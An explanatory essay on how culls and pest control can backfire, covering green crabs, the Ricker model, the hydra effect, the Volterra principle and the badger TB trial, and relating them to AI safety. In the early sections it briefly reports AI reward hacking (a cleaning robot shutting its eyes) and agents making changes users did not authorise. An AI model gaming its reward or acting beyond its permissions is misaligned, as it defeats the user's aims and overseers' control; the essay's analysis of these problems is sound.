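# When culling and pest control make the problem worse, and what this shows about AI systems acting on adaptive systems

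## What counts as a backfire, and why AI researchers cite ecosystems

Pest control means reducing the number of animals that harm crops, livestock, wildlife or human health, usually by killing them or by bringing in something that eats them. It often works, but some programmes have ended with more of the animals than there were at the start. In 2009 biologists began trapping European green crabs, an invasive predator, in Seadrift Lagoon in central California, and by 2013 they had cut the population from 125,000 to fewer than 10,000. By August 2014 the lagoon held about 300,000. In *Stage-specific overcompensation, the hydra effect*, Grosholz, Ashton and colleagues (2021) attribute the rise to the trapping, because the traps had mostly caught adults, which eat young crabs.

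Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence could cause harm and how to prevent it, cite such stories as warnings. An AI system with a number to improve and the power to act is in a similar position to the trappers, and it may get a similar result if what it acts on responds. How good these warnings are depends on what happened in the stories and on a few distinctions that the word "backfire" tends to blur.

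### The basic terms

An optimizer is any agent, human or machine, that chooses actions to raise or lower a measured quantity. The trappers at Seadrift were optimizers, and so is a program that sets fishing quotas to maximize the catch. The target metric is the quantity an intervention is supposed to improve, such as crab numbers, the incidence of a disease, or lambs lost to predators.

A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to what someone does to them. For example, the animals that survive a cull may eat better, breed more or move somewhere else, so the manager who comes back the next year faces a different population.

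An intervention backfires when it leaves the target metric worse than it would have been otherwise. Harm to anything other than that metric is a side effect.

Two kinds of mistake can cause either result. In model misspecification, the agent's model of how the world responds has the wrong structure, so no setting of its parameters makes it right. For example, a trapper might assume that the number of young crabs next year depends only on the number of egg-bearing females this year. That model leaves out cannibalism, and a better estimate of how many eggs each female carries won't correct the omission. In reward misspecification, designers give the agent an objective that differs from what they want.

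The two are easy to confuse, because one story can often be told either way. Dan Hendrycks (2025), in the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, retells the Chinese campaign of 1958 against sparrows, which officials believed were eating the grain. People killed sparrows in huge numbers. Sparrows also eat locusts, and on Hendrycks's account the locusts then multiplied and destroyed more of the crop than the sparrows had. If the officials asked for dead sparrows when what they wanted was grain, the objective was wrong. If they aimed at grain and believed that fewer sparrows meant more of it, the model was wrong. The choice of metric also settles whether the campaign backfired at all, since by a count of sparrows it was a triumph. (Hendrycks adds that bad weather and decisions about food distribution also played a part in the famine that followed, so the sparrows' share of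 the blame is uncertain.)

### Three outcomes, and the comparison each one needs

A disappointing programme may leave its target metric unchanged, make it worse (a backfire), or improve it while harming something else. Hendrycks makes the same distinctions, warning that attempts to fix complex problems may "be ineffective, have negative side effects, or even backfire", though a single case can fit more than one category. According to Hendrycks, the cane toads that Australians brought in during the 1930s to eat beetles in the sugarcane did not solve the beetle problem and also poisoned native animals.

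If a programme has no effect, its managers can drop it or try harder, but if it has backfired, trying harder may make things worse. A side effect has to be weighed against the programme's benefits. It is also the hardest of the three for an optimizer to detect, because the damage lies outside the metric it tracks. An agent that tracks its own metric has at least some chance of detecting a backfire.

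But only some chance, because all three verdicts rest on something nobody observes. Write M₁ for the metric after the programme and M₀ for what it would have been on the same date with no programme. The effect is M₁ − M₀. For a count of pests, an effect of zero is a failure and a positive effect is a backfire. A side effect has the same form, with some other quantity in place of the metric. M₀ never happened, so people commonly fall back on the figure from before the programme, M_b, and what they then calculate is

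M₁ − M_b = (M₁ − M₀) + (M₀ − M_b).

The last thing to account for is the change that would have happened without the cull. A useful cull can look like a backfire if pests were increasing across the whole region, and a general decline can hide a real backfire. The second risk is greater because managers tend to start culling when numbers are unusually high and likely to fall on their own. At Seadrift, Grosholz and colleagues could compare the lagoon with four nearby bays where nobody was removing crabs. None of those bays had a similar jump in 2014, so a good year for crabs along the whole coast is unlikely to explain the lagoon's increase.

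Conservationists have had the same trouble evaluating their own projects. *Money for Nothing?* (2006), a call for better evaluation, argues that field staff mostly record descriptive indicators of activity, when the basic question is what would have happened without the intervention. In pest control, the number of animals killed is such an indicator, and it can rise every year while the pest population also rises. *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions* (2014) points out that where biodiversity is already falling, a project that slows the decline may have succeeded even though the decline continues.

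Antibiotics are a good test of the definition. Hendrycks discusses them among systems that counteract interventions, since bacteria have evolved resistance, and he cites a 2019 figure of more than 35,000 deaths a year in the United States from resistant strains. He also cites an estimate that antibiotics were saving around 200,000 American lives a year in the early 2000s. Compared with a world without the drugs, antibiotics are still a success, though resistance is reducing their benefit, and Hendrycks declines to call them a failed intervention. The crab count at Seadrift was far above its starting level in 2014, but continued trapping then brought it down again, so a verdict on that programme needs to include the date it applies to.

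### How ecosystems entered AI safety writing

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the standard early statement of the side-effects problem, describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way and knocking it over saves a little time, the robot will knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but no one can list everything else the robot might damage, such as the walls and electrical sockets. An objective that mentions only one aspect of a large environment makes the robot indifferent to the rest. The paper predicts that such disruptions will be harmful on average, because the current state of the environment may already reflect what people want.

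Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by the source of the error. Side effects and reward hacking both come from a wrong objective. In reward hacking, an agent scores well in a way that defeats the purpose, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess shuts its eyes. They put into a separate class the cases where the objective is correct but the agent acts badly because it learned from poor or insufficient data, or because its model is not expressive enough. The crab removal belongs in that class, because the trappers were right to want fewer crabs but wrong about how the crab population would respond to trapping. So an ecological backfire is often a different problem from a side effect like the broken vase, though writers tend to mention the two together.

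The paper does raise one problem that ecology shares. A robot penalized for any change from the starting state will try to stop changes it did not cause, including other people's actions. The paper therefore suggests comparing the world with what it would have become had the robot done nothing, which is again M₀.

Researchers can now count side effects in working AI agents. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) returned to a test of 690 office tasks and found that unintended harmful actions, such as emailing the wrong person, had fallen from 26% of tasks for GPT-4 in 2024 to 1.9% for Claude Fable 5. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks, some with ambiguous instructions and some with traps built into the way the tools depend on one another. The agents made changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the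 runs that reached the goal. The two tests differ enough in design that their rates do not conflict. Neither measures backfires of the ecological kind, because a calendar does not respond to deleted entries the way a pest population can respond to culling, by breeding faster.

AI researchers cite ecosystems as examples of complex adaptive systems. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, argued in *Complex systems are hard to control* (2023) that the usual tools of engineering (reliability, modularity, redundancy) will not be enough to make AI safe. Complex adaptive systems have emergent behaviour, which cannot easily be reduced to the behaviour of the parts, and feedback loops, in which the parts keep influencing one another. As a result, they resist pressure or respond to it out of proportion. Steinhardt's examples include traffic and central banking. In his ecological example,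 a park introduces a predator to reduce an invasive species, and the predator also eats native species.

That example is weak evidence. It doesn't identify the park, the predator or the year. By the terms above, it describes a side effect, and it leaves out whether the invasive species declined. According to a note at the end of the post, GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, produced the examples and Steinhardt edited them. The general claim could still be true, but learning how often such things happen, or why, requires documented cases.

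Hendrycks, whom Steinhardt credits as an early proponent of the complex-systems view, does give places and dates in his textbook. He explains the failures through stable states. Just as a ball kicked up the side of a valley rolls back down, a complex system may have restoring forces that undo an intervention, so it can be wiser to reshape the valley than to keep kicking the ball. He calls his explanations of which forces were at work in particular cases "largely speculative". He also lists successes, including the eradication of smallpox and the recovery of the ozone layer, and says that introducing predators to control pests has worked well in some places.

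Critics of this line of thought point to successful interventions. A writer on the blog The Roots of Progress calls the idea that people cannot control complex systems "just wrong", at least in the ways that matter, and cites infectious disease as proof. Although pathogens evolve, sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics have made people steadily safer for about 150 years. A reader who replied to Steinhardt's post objected that its examples are mostly single attempts, whereas a controller who can try again learns from each failure. The reader also found the thesis nearly circular, since people partly define complexity by how hard a system is to understand.

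The point about repeated attempts seems largely right, and the later history of the crabs fits it. It applies less where the first attempt does lasting damage, as with an introduced species that nobody can remove. The claim that "complex systems are hard to control" is too vague to test. More useful questions are which interventions, on which systems, made the target metric worse, and what the people in charge could have known beforehand.

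### AI as the system and AI as the agent

Two claims run through these texts, and the record of pest control bears on them very differently.

Steinhardt's main claim is that deep neural networks are themselves complex adaptive systems. The developer is the optimizer, and the network responds. Networks learn redundant copies of the same function, and new abilities appear as they grow. Steinhardt considers the objection that a neuron, unlike an animal or a firm, is not an adaptive agent. He replies that groups of neurons might come to act like agents, and that a network in use interacts with people, who are adaptive agents. He concedes that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet commonplace in networks when he wrote. Hendrycks makes the same claim but uses a looser definition, in which a complex system is one whose collective features nobody can in practice derive from its isolated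 parts. He treats adaptation as only one of seven typical marks of such a system, and notes that large language models mostly stay fixed once training ends.

The other claim is that AI systems act on complex adaptive systems. Steinhardt briefly notes that users, other AI systems and the internet form a larger adaptive system around any deployed model, and that some people in it will try to get past the developers' safeguards. Hendrycks calls this nested complexity. Here the AI system is the optimizer, in the same role as the trapper.

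Culls and poisonings are evidence about the second situation, in which an agent with a target acts on a population that reacts. They would bear on Steinhardt's main claim only if a network's weights were analogous to a population of animals, and nothing in the ecology shows that they are. The claim about AI as an agent does not depend on that analogy, because a perfectly predictable program with a bad model of crabs would have made the same mistake as the trappers.

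### What each kind of evidence can show

A population model is a set of equations for births, deaths and sometimes movement. Researchers can use it to prove that killing animals raises their number under stated assumptions, and to identify which assumption is responsible for the increase. Fieldwork is needed to find out whether any real population meets those assumptions.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which areas get the treatment, so that treated and untreated areas differ only by chance at the start. *Principles and framework for assessing the risk of bias*, a guide for reviewers of environmental research, treats random selection as necessary for removing every source of bias. The trial estimates the average effect of one method, at one intensity, in the kind of place where it ran. This estimate may be of little use for explaining how the treatment produced the effect,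 or for predicting what a cull twice as thorough would do.

Where researchers cannot randomise, they can measure treated and untreated sites before and after treatment. The estimated effect is the change at the treated sites minus the change at the untreated ones, which is correct if both groups would have changed by the same amount without treatment. The crab study comes close to this design but has only one treated lagoon. Records from routine control programmes cover far larger areas, but managers send hunters where losses are worst, so killing and losses can rise together even when the killing helps.

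Case histories can establish what people did, in what order, and sometimes how the harm came about. Their weak point is M₀, which someone has to reconstruct. *Evaluating past and future contributions of conservation programs to species recovery* (2025) describes how conservationists now do this from trend data, expert judgement and population models, which costs less than running experiments. The reconstruction can be no more reliable than the judgement and models used to make it.

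Only syntheses, which pool many studies, can show how common an outcome is. They inherit the faults of those studies, and a spectacular failure is probably more likely to be written up than a dull success. *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs* (2020) measures the bias from study design in the environmental and social sciences. Before-and-after comparisons without controls performed very poorly, and comparisons of treated and untreated sites at one time were more biased than designs that also used data from before the intervention. Randomised designs and before-and-after designs with controls were the least biased, but researchers used them much less often than the weaker ones.

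## Population models in which killing animals increases their number

If trappers remove a fifth of a population every year and the survivors don't make up for the loss, the population shrinks by a fifth a year until no animals are left. In practice, survivors usually make up for some of the loss, and in some population models they compensate so strongly that the population ends up larger than if none had been killed.

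### Density dependence and compensation

The response comes from density dependence, the effect of a population's size on its own birth and death rates. Ecologists have used more than 60 terms for it, according to *Density dependence* (Herrando-Pérez, Delean and colleagues, 2012). Crowded animals usually get less food each, so fewer of them survive and the survivors have fewer young. A cull relieves the crowding, which can raise survival and births among the remaining animals.

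Suppose an island has 1,000 rabbits in autumn and enough winter food for 600. If nobody shoots any, 400 starve. If hunters shoot 200, only 200 starve. Either way, 600 are alive in spring. This is complete compensation, because better survival has replaced every rabbit shot. If the hunters shoot 500, better survival alone cannot fully compensate, because only 500 rabbits are left.

Overcompensation requires crowding to do more damage than that. Suppose instead that 1,000 rabbits eat all the island's food by midwinter and only 400 survive until spring, whereas 800 rabbits would have made the food last and 600 would have survived. Shooting 200 rabbits in autumn then adds 200 to the spring count. This can happen under scramble competition, in which all the animals eat from the same shrinking supply and many get too little to survive, so each extra animal can cause more than one additional death.

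### An annual cull in the Ricker model

The fisheries biologist W. E. Ricker published a simple model with this property in 1954, and Schröder, van Leeuwen and Cameron (2014), in *When less is more*, trace the idea that deaths can increase a population back to it. Suppose that managers count N animals and then kill a fraction h of them before the breeding season. The survivors, S = (1 − h)N, breed, and next year's count is

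S · exp(r(1 − S/K)).

K is the population size at which unculled animals exactly replace themselves. The parameter r sets how fast the animals multiply when they have plenty of room. Under those conditions, each survivor leaves up to e^r animals the following year, or about 4.5 if r = 1.5.

To find where the population settles, set next year's count equal to this year's:

N = (1 − h)N · exp(r(1 − (1 − h)N/K)).

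Dividing by N, taking logarithms and rearranging gives the equilibrium count just before the cull:

N* = K(1 + ln(1 − h)/r)/(1 − h).

For a small cull, ln(1 − h) is close to −h and 1/(1 − h) is close to 1 + h, so N* is approximately K(1 + h(1 − 1/r)). This is greater than K when r is greater than 1, so a small cull then raises the count. With r = 1.5, killing 1% of the animals every year raises the count by about 0.3%.

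The table uses K = 1,000 and r = 1.5. Its last column uses the Beverton–Holt model, another standard fisheries equation, for comparison. In that model, next year's count is RS/(1 + (R − 1)S/K). Setting R to e^1.5 gives both models the same growth at low numbers.

| Share killed each year | Ricker, count before the cull | Ricker, count after the cull | Beverton–Holt, count before the cull |
|---|---|---|---|
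| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 1,064 | 851 | 928 |
| 39% | 1,099 | 670 | 816 |
| 60% | 973 | 389 | 569 |
| 70% | 658 | 197 | 330 |
| Above about 78% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first year, a 20% cull reduces the population from 1,000 animals to 800. With less crowding, each survivor leaves an average of 1.35 animals, so the next count is 1,080. The following count is 1,060, and the population soon settles at 1,064. Any annual cull below about 58% leaves the count higher than it would be without a cull.

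The cull increases the population because K/r breeders, or 667 here, produce the most animals. An unculled population of 1,000 has more breeders than that, and crowding reduces the total they produce. A 39% cull reduces the breeders to about 667, and a heavier one leaves too few. When r is below 1, K/r is greater than K, so every cull reduces the count. In this model, therefore, culling can increase numbers only in species whose uncrowded survivors can each leave more than about 2.7 animals a year later.

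In the Beverton–Holt model, production never falls as breeders are added. *Infection-induced increases to population size during cycles in a discrete-time epidemic model* describes this model's growth as compensatory and the Ricker model's as overcompensatory. The Beverton–Holt equilibrium count, K(R − 1/(1 − h))/(R − 1), decreases with h for every R above 1. A manager who used this model for a population that really followed Ricker's would never predict an increase from culling, whatever values of R and K they chose. This misspecification would be hard to notice before culling began, because both models predict the same unculled population and the same level of culling needed to wipe it out.

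The effect grows with r. Liz and Hilker (2014), in *Harvesting and Dynamics in Some One-Dimensional Population Models*, report a proof that the average count rises with the cull up to h = 1 − e^(1−r), even if the population never settles at a steady level. At r = 3 that limit is 86%, where the average is about two and a half times K. The population goes extinct at 95%. A manager who kept raising the share killed would therefore see the count rise over most of the range and then collapse.

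Liz and Hilker also describe a case in which animals at low numbers have trouble finding mates. If such a population breeds very fast and is not culled, it overshoots its food supply, crashes, and dies out from almost any starting number. With an annual cull of between about 9% and 91%, it avoids the overshoot and can persist, so a programme to control such a species as a pest could be what keeps it alive.

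### When to count, and when to cull

At a 20% cull, the count is 1,064 just before the killing and 851 just after it. Without culling it would be 1,000, so the cull has backfired by the first count but succeeded by the second. Managers who count just after the cull will always see a decrease. Hilker and Liz (2013), in *Harvesting, census timing and "hidden" hydra effects*, warn that a pest-control programme can backfire in this way without anyone noticing. The relevant count depends on when the animals do their damage. If they eat the crop in the weeks before the cull, it is 1,064.

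The date of the cull also affects how many animals remain. Liz and Hilker review a model in which animals store up energy for breeding throughout the season, so a cull partway through reduces crowding only from then on. With the same parameters and the count fixed at the start of the season, a 20% cull leaves 1,064 animals if it happens immediately, 953 if it happens halfway through and 851 if it happens at the end. The timing does not change the share that managers would have to kill to eliminate the population.

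Crowding may also have effects that a cull comes too late to undo. In *Potential Impact of Carry-Over Effects in the Dynamics and Management*, Liz and Ruiz-Herrera (2016) extend the Ricker model so that crowding outside the breeding season can leave animals in poor condition and make them breed badly. They base this on laboratory work with fruit flies. At r = 1.8 without this effect, raising the death rate from 20% to 40% increases the population. If the effect is strong enough, it removes the increase, because a large population before the deaths reduces the breeding that follows. So even a fast-breeding species with Ricker-type crowding may decline when culled.

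### Juveniles and adults

The Ricker model treats all animals as alike, but traps and poisons often remove mainly one age group, as the traps for green crabs at Seadrift Lagoon did. In *When can efforts to control nuisance and invasive species backfire?*, Zipkin, Kraft and colleagues (2009) built a general model with a juvenile and an adult stage to find out in which species removal is likely to backfire. The number of young each adult produces mattered most. When it was high, the potential for overcompensation was significant even if fairly few animals survived from one year to the next. They consider the risk greatest in species that breed at set times, produce many young per adult, have a short juvenile stage and survive at fairly constant rates.

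If there are A adults and each has b(A) young, total births are A · b(A). Killing adults increases the number of juveniles if total births rise as A falls, which happens when crowding has severely reduced the number of young each adult has. In Zipkin and colleagues' model, even killing juveniles can increase their number, because fewer of them grow up and the less crowded adults then have more young in total. Breeding in pulses seems to matter for this last result. Sorenson and Cortez (2020), in *How intra-stage and inter-stage competition affect overcompensation in density and hydra effects*, found it in a two-stage model with continuous breeding only when the death rate of adults falls as they become more numerous.

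Removal can also make numbers unstable, so that they swing between high and low years. Zipkin and colleagues found this less often than overcompensation, and only when the removal targeted adults in species with both high fecundity and high adult survival. Liz and Hilker show similar behaviour in a one-dimensional model, a version of the Ricker model in which 55% of the adults survive each year and r = 4. The population is steady without harvesting, oscillates indefinitely at a 30% harvest, becomes steady again at 70% and dies out at 96%. A manager who judged such a programme by a single year could easily mistake the low point of a cycle it had caused for a lasting decline.

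Laboratory work supports the idea that the outcome depends on which life stage is crowded. In the 1950s A. J. Nicholson kept blowflies on fixed rations and varied whether the adults or the larvae ran short of food. According to Schröder and colleagues, killing flies led to more juveniles when adult food was limited and more adults when larval food was limited. The result does not depend on which stage the experimenter kills. In later experiments with a small fish, the least killifish, the weight of juveniles rose whether the experimenters removed juveniles or adults.

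In most of these experiments the total population still fell. The choice of target metric matters in pest control because only some life stages may do the damage. If larvae eat the crop, a programme that halves the adults and doubles the larvae has backfired, even if the total number of insects is lower.

### The hydra effect

Peter Abrams, an ecologist at the University of Toronto, and his co-authors named an increase in the whole population the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew two heads for each one cut off. In *His math models may help fix fisheries* (2005), an interview in the university's student newspaper, The Varsity, Abrams warned that as fishing intensifies, a stock may grow until it reaches a threshold and then collapse without a gradual decline to alert anyone. He concluded that conservationists should not take a large or growing population as a sign of safety.

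Abrams later identified three main routes to the effect, which Schröder and colleagues describe. In one, the deaths and the density dependence happen at different times, as in the Ricker example, where the cull comes before the season in which crowding is harmful. McIntire and Juliano (2018) tested this with mosquitoes and found that deaths early in the life cycle left more adults than later deaths did.

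Killing animals can also increase their number through their food supply, if they exploit it less intensively as more of them die. Grass cropped to stubble grows slowly. If sheep on an overgrazed pasture graze less, the grass may recover to a height at which it grows faster and can feed more sheep. Animals may exploit their food less because, for example, danger makes them spend more time hiding. Abrams calls this mechanism prudent resource exploitation, although the animals need not intend it.

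The remaining route applies to populations that rise and fall in cycles with their food. Extra deaths can make the cycles smaller and shorter, which can raise the average population over a whole cycle even though the peaks are lower. Schröder and colleagues point out that in the standard models this depends on food that reproduces, such as living prey, and grows fastest at intermediate abundance. If food arrives at a constant rate however much the animals eat, the effect disappears. *Hydra effects in stable communities and their implications for system dynamics* (Cortez and Abrams, 2016) shows that in communities of several species that have settled at a steady state, a species can show a hydra effect only if holding its numbers fixed at that state would make the system unstable.

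Abrams predicted that killing animals can increase their number at a stable equilibrium only if there is overcompensation in some rate of breeding or maturing, meaning that a more crowded stage produces less in total. Sorenson and Cortez later proved this for models with two life stages but found that it fails with three or more, where strong competition between stages can be enough to cause the increase. A biologist who measured each stage separately and found no overcompensation therefore could not rule out that culling would increase the population.

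### The Volterra principle

Killing a pest can also increase its numbers if the same method kills whatever eats it. The mathematician Vito Volterra arrived at this result from fishery statistics. As Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, recounts, fishing in the Adriatic declined during the First World War, and predatory fish became more common relative to their prey. After the war fishing resumed and the ratio shifted back. Volterra explained this with two equations, where x is the number of prey and y the number of predators:

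dx/dt = rx − axy

dy/dt = bxy − my.

Without predators the prey grow at a rate r, and without prey the predators die off at a rate m. The constants a and b describe how much predation costs the prey and benefits the predators. Now let the prey be a pest, and add a poison that kills both species at a rate q:

dx/dt = (r − q)x − axy

dy/dt = bxy − (m + q)y.

In this model the two populations cycle repeatedly. Dividing the second equation by y gives the predators' growth rate per head, bx − (m + q). Over a complete cycle the predators return to their starting number, so this rate must average zero, and the average number of pests is therefore (m + q)/b. The same step with the first equation gives an average of (r − q)/a predators. As long as q is smaller than r, using more poison raises the average number of pests and lowers the average number of predators.

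With r = 1 and m = 0.5 per year, a = 0.01 and b = 0.001, there are on average 500 pests and 100 predators without poison. A poison that kills both at a rate of 0.2 per year changes the averages to 700 pests and 80 predators. If spraying began at the original averages, both populations would decline at first, so the early results would look good. The pests would start to recover once there were fewer than 80 predators.

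A poison that spares the predators does less harm, but it still leaves the average at 500 pests, because that number depends only on how many pests the predators need to replace their own losses. The poison kills pests that the predators would have eaten, so the number of predators falls to 80. To eliminate the pest, the poison has to kill it faster than it can breed.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust this principle. Räz notes that many mathematical biologists regard the original equations as unrealistic, partly because small additions to them change how the system behaves. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, reply that the principle survives in several other models, including simulations of individual animals. It also holds when the prey have a limited food supply or the predators can eat only so much. Räz proves it for a family of equations in which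 predators catch more when prey are more abundant. It holds there because predators that die faster need more prey to keep up their numbers. The result fails if the poison kills so many predators that they would need more prey than the environment can support.

The philosophers of biology Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober object that agreement among idealised models is not evidence about nature, because all of them may be wrong. Räz accepts that the mathematics cannot confirm the principle, and describes Volterra's result as an explanation of how the Adriatic pattern could have arisen. Still, a manager can apply the principle by checking, before spraying, whether predators are keeping the pest down and whether the poison kills those predators. Pest outbreaks after insecticide use are the principle's best-known application.

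### Replacement by immigration

All the models so far concern closed populations. If a culled area is open, animals coming in from outside can compensate for the cull even if the survivors do not breed or survive any better.

Take an area that normally holds 100 animals, surrounded by land at the same density where nobody is culling. Suppose that births and natural deaths cancel out, that managers kill animals at a rate c, and that movement closes the gap with the surroundings at a rate d. Then

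dN/dt = d(100 − N) − cN,

and the population settles at 100d/(c + d). With c = 0.5 and d = 2 per year, 80 animals remain and the managers kill 40 a year. If the area is nearly isolated, with d = 0.1, the same effort leaves only 17 animals and the managers kill about 8 a year. The less effective cull produces five times as many carcasses, so the number killed is a particularly bad measure of success in an open area.

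This simple immigration cannot push the number above 100, since the inflow stops when the densities are equal. For culling to raise the number further, something else has to change. For example, an adult that defends a territory may keep out several young animals, all of which could settle there after it dies. The result also depends on where managers draw the boundary, because animals that move into the culled area leave the surrounding land. The regional population may therefore fall while the local count barely changes.

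Harvesting can also increase a regional population. Strevens and Bonsall (2011), in *The impact of alternative harvesting strategies in a resource-consumer metapopulation*, found larger regional populations with harvesting than without it in a laboratory system of linked patches. Removing a fixed proportion of the animals gave the largest populations and the fewest local extinctions, while setting aside refuges gave smaller populations. They suggest that faster turnover within the patches may have favored animals that disperse.

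### Evidence outside the models

These models don't show how many real pest populations meet their conditions. *The impact of mortality on predator population size and stability* (2005), a study of predators whose prey have distinct life stages, found that higher mortality increased predator numbers over large ranges of parameters. It raised the question of whether such increases occur in nature and, if not, what prevents them. Zipkin and colleagues also say the extent of the problem in real removal programmes is difficult to determine, and call for more removal experiments.

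For years, models predicted hydra effects that few observations supported. Sieber and Hilker wrote in *The hydra effect in predator-prey models* that there was "almost no empirical evidence yet" for them in natural or laboratory populations. Schröder and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found that increases were nearly always confined to one life stage. They expect such increases to be common in nature but true hydra effects to be "scarce", because most animals grow and mature in ways that the simplest models ignore. The clearest exception in their review was a single-celled organism that fed on live bacteria. Its total numbers rose when experimenters removed 30% of the population at a time.

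Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Sorenson and Cortez list five studies in which total numbers rose with mortality, including in fish populations. Schröder and colleagues attribute some such increases to a surplus of juveniles and reserve the term "hydra effect" mainly for a different mechanism. They also distinguish the number of animals from their total weight, since a lake may hold more fish that weigh less in total. For a manager trying to reduce the number of animals, a cull that increases it has backfired whichever mechanism is responsible.

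The shape of density dependence in real populations gives another reason to expect fewer backfires than the Ricker model suggests. *On the Regulation of Populations of Mammals, Birds, Fish, and Insects* (2005) estimated this shape from 1,780 series of counts. Growth per head typically fell steeply as small populations increased, then levelled off. In the Ricker model, the logarithm of growth per head falls in a straight line. If real curves are flatter near K, removing an animal there helps the rest less, so a small cull would raise the count only if the population bred faster than r = 1 implies.

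But failing to observe the effect is weak evidence that it is absent. Many experiments use a single, high death rate, and comparing only no cull with a 70% cull in the Ricker table would show a decline. Schröder and colleagues add that most laboratories supply food at a constant rate, which rules out some forms of the effect. In the wild, it takes many years of counts to estimate the average size of a cycling population reliably, and counting in the wrong season can hide the increase. A convincing test would need several intensities of culling, comparable areas without culling, and counts at the time of year when the animals do their damage.

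## The randomised badger trial and the perturbation effect

In the last section's models, a cull backfires by leaving more animals than there would otherwise have been. A cull can also leave fewer animals but more of the disease they carry, if the survivors move around and mix more. The main evidence for this comes from the Randomised Badger Culling Trial, which ran in England from 1998 to 2005 to test whether killing badgers reduces tuberculosis in cattle. Researchers have raised the same possibility about culls of foxes, rats and vampire bats.

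### Bovine tuberculosis

The bacterium *Mycobacterium bovis* causes tuberculosis (TB) in cattle, badgers and many other mammals, including people. Vets in Britain test cattle herds for it, and farmers have to send infected animals to slaughter. A positive test in a herd is called a "breakdown", and the farmer can't freely move cattle until the herd tests clear. *Bovine TB strategy review update* (Godfray, Hewinson and colleagues, 2025), a report to the British government, puts the cost in England at about £100 million a year for taxpayers and probably another £75 million for farmers.

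Badger culling began in 1973, at first by gassing setts with hydrogen cyanide. According to *Wild Animal Tuberculosis*, a review of the disease in wildlife, a 1980 government report recommended culling near affected farms, at setts where badgers tested positive, and a 1986 one questioned whether that worked or was worth the money. A third, the Krebs report, concluded that badgers were a significant source of infection in cattle but that the evidence was indirect, and it recommended an experiment.

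An experiment was needed because cattle also infect one another. *Impact of test, vaccinate and remove protocol on home ranges* notes that most cases in cattle are thought to arise that way. When cattle and badgers carry the same strain, it is often unclear which infected the other. If TB declined on a farm after a cull, the reason could be better cattle testing or an ordinary fluctuation.

### The design

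The investigators chose 30 areas of about 100 km² each, all with high rates of cattle TB, and grouped them into ten matched sets of three, called triplets. They surveyed every area for badgers. Then, in front of an independent witness, they randomly assigned one area in each triplet to each of these treatments:

- Proactive culling: remove as many badgers as possible from all accessible land, and repeat the cull about once a year.
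- Reactive culling: cull only on or near farms where cattle had recently had TB.
- Survey only: no culling.

Field teams caught badgers in cage traps and shot them. They completed the first proactive cull in each triplet between December 1998 and December 2002, pausing during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. All culling stopped in October 2005, so some triplets had more than twice as many years of culling as others.

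The main outcome was the number of confirmed breakdowns. A breakdown counts as confirmed if, after slaughter, inspectors find lesions typical of TB in at least one animal or a laboratory grows the bacterium from it. Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2024) write in the first part of *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses of the Randomised Badger Culling Trial* that the scientists in charge settled on their statistical methods before they had any data on breakdowns, and that an independent auditor reviewed the work. The scientists also counted breakdowns on farms up to 2 km outside the trial areas, which turned out to be very important.

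### What the trial found

An interim analysis in 2003 found more confirmed breakdowns in the reactive areas than in the unculled ones, which led to the suspension of reactive culling. Localised culling appeared to have increased the breakdowns it was meant to reduce. Because the culling ended early, nobody knows whether the increase would have faded with repeated culls.

The main results for proactive culling appeared in *Nature* in 2006. From the first cull until September 2005, confirmed breakdowns were 18.7% lower inside culled areas than in unculled ones, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) of 6.2% to 29.4%. On land within 2 km of the culled areas, breakdowns were 28.8% higher than on land around the unculled areas, with an interval of 5.0% to 57.9%.

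Both effects changed over time. Jenkins, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2010), in *The Duration of the Effects of Repeated Widespread Badger Culling on Cattle Tuberculosis*, followed the same farms until July 2009. In the table, a minus sign means fewer confirmed breakdowns than in or around the unculled areas. The later periods begin one year after the last cull.

| Period | Inside culled areas (95% interval) | Up to 2 km outside (95% interval) |
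|---|---|---|
| First to second cull | −3.5% (−30.6 to +34.1) | +43.1% (−5.6 to +116.8) |
| Second to third cull | −12.8% (−36.6 to +20.1) | +22.8% (−16.9 to +81.7) |
| Third to fourth cull | −39.4% (−57.6 to −13.4) | +17.8% (−23.4 to +81.1) |
| After the fourth cull | −31.5% (−46.8 to −11.9) | +14.7% (−13.8 to +52.6) |
| Whole culling period | −23.2% (−32.7 to −12.4) | +24.5% (−0.6 to +56.0) |
| Months 1–6 afterwards | −52.7% (−71.8 to −20.8) | −17.5% (−51.2 to +39.5) |
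| Months 25–30 afterwards | −35.0% (−59.5 to +4.3) | +14.1% (−33.5 to +95.5) |
| Months 31–36 afterwards | +9.9% (−36.7 to +90.7) | −2.1% (−55.2 to +113.8) |

The harm outside seems to have come before the benefit inside, so a manager who stopped after one cull would have had most of the harm and almost none of the benefit. But the intervals are wide, and every one in the right-hand column includes zero. The downward trend outside could also be chance (p = 0.077).

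Jenkins and colleagues could no longer detect the benefit inside the culled areas three years into the period after culling. Mills and colleagues summarise a later, more favourable analysis that ran to March 2013, in which confirmed breakdowns over the whole period after the trial were 25.9% lower in the culled areas than in the unculled areas.

### The perturbation effect

The proposed explanation for the harm is the perturbation effect, in which surviving animals change how they move and mix in ways that can spread disease. Badgers live in social groups, each with its own territory, and rarely move between groups, which tends to keep an infection within a few of them. A cull kills some members of a group and may empty the territory next door. The survivors range further, and badgers from neighbouring groups, including some from outside the cull area, move into the vacated land. Each infected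 badger then meets more badgers and visits land used by more cattle herds.

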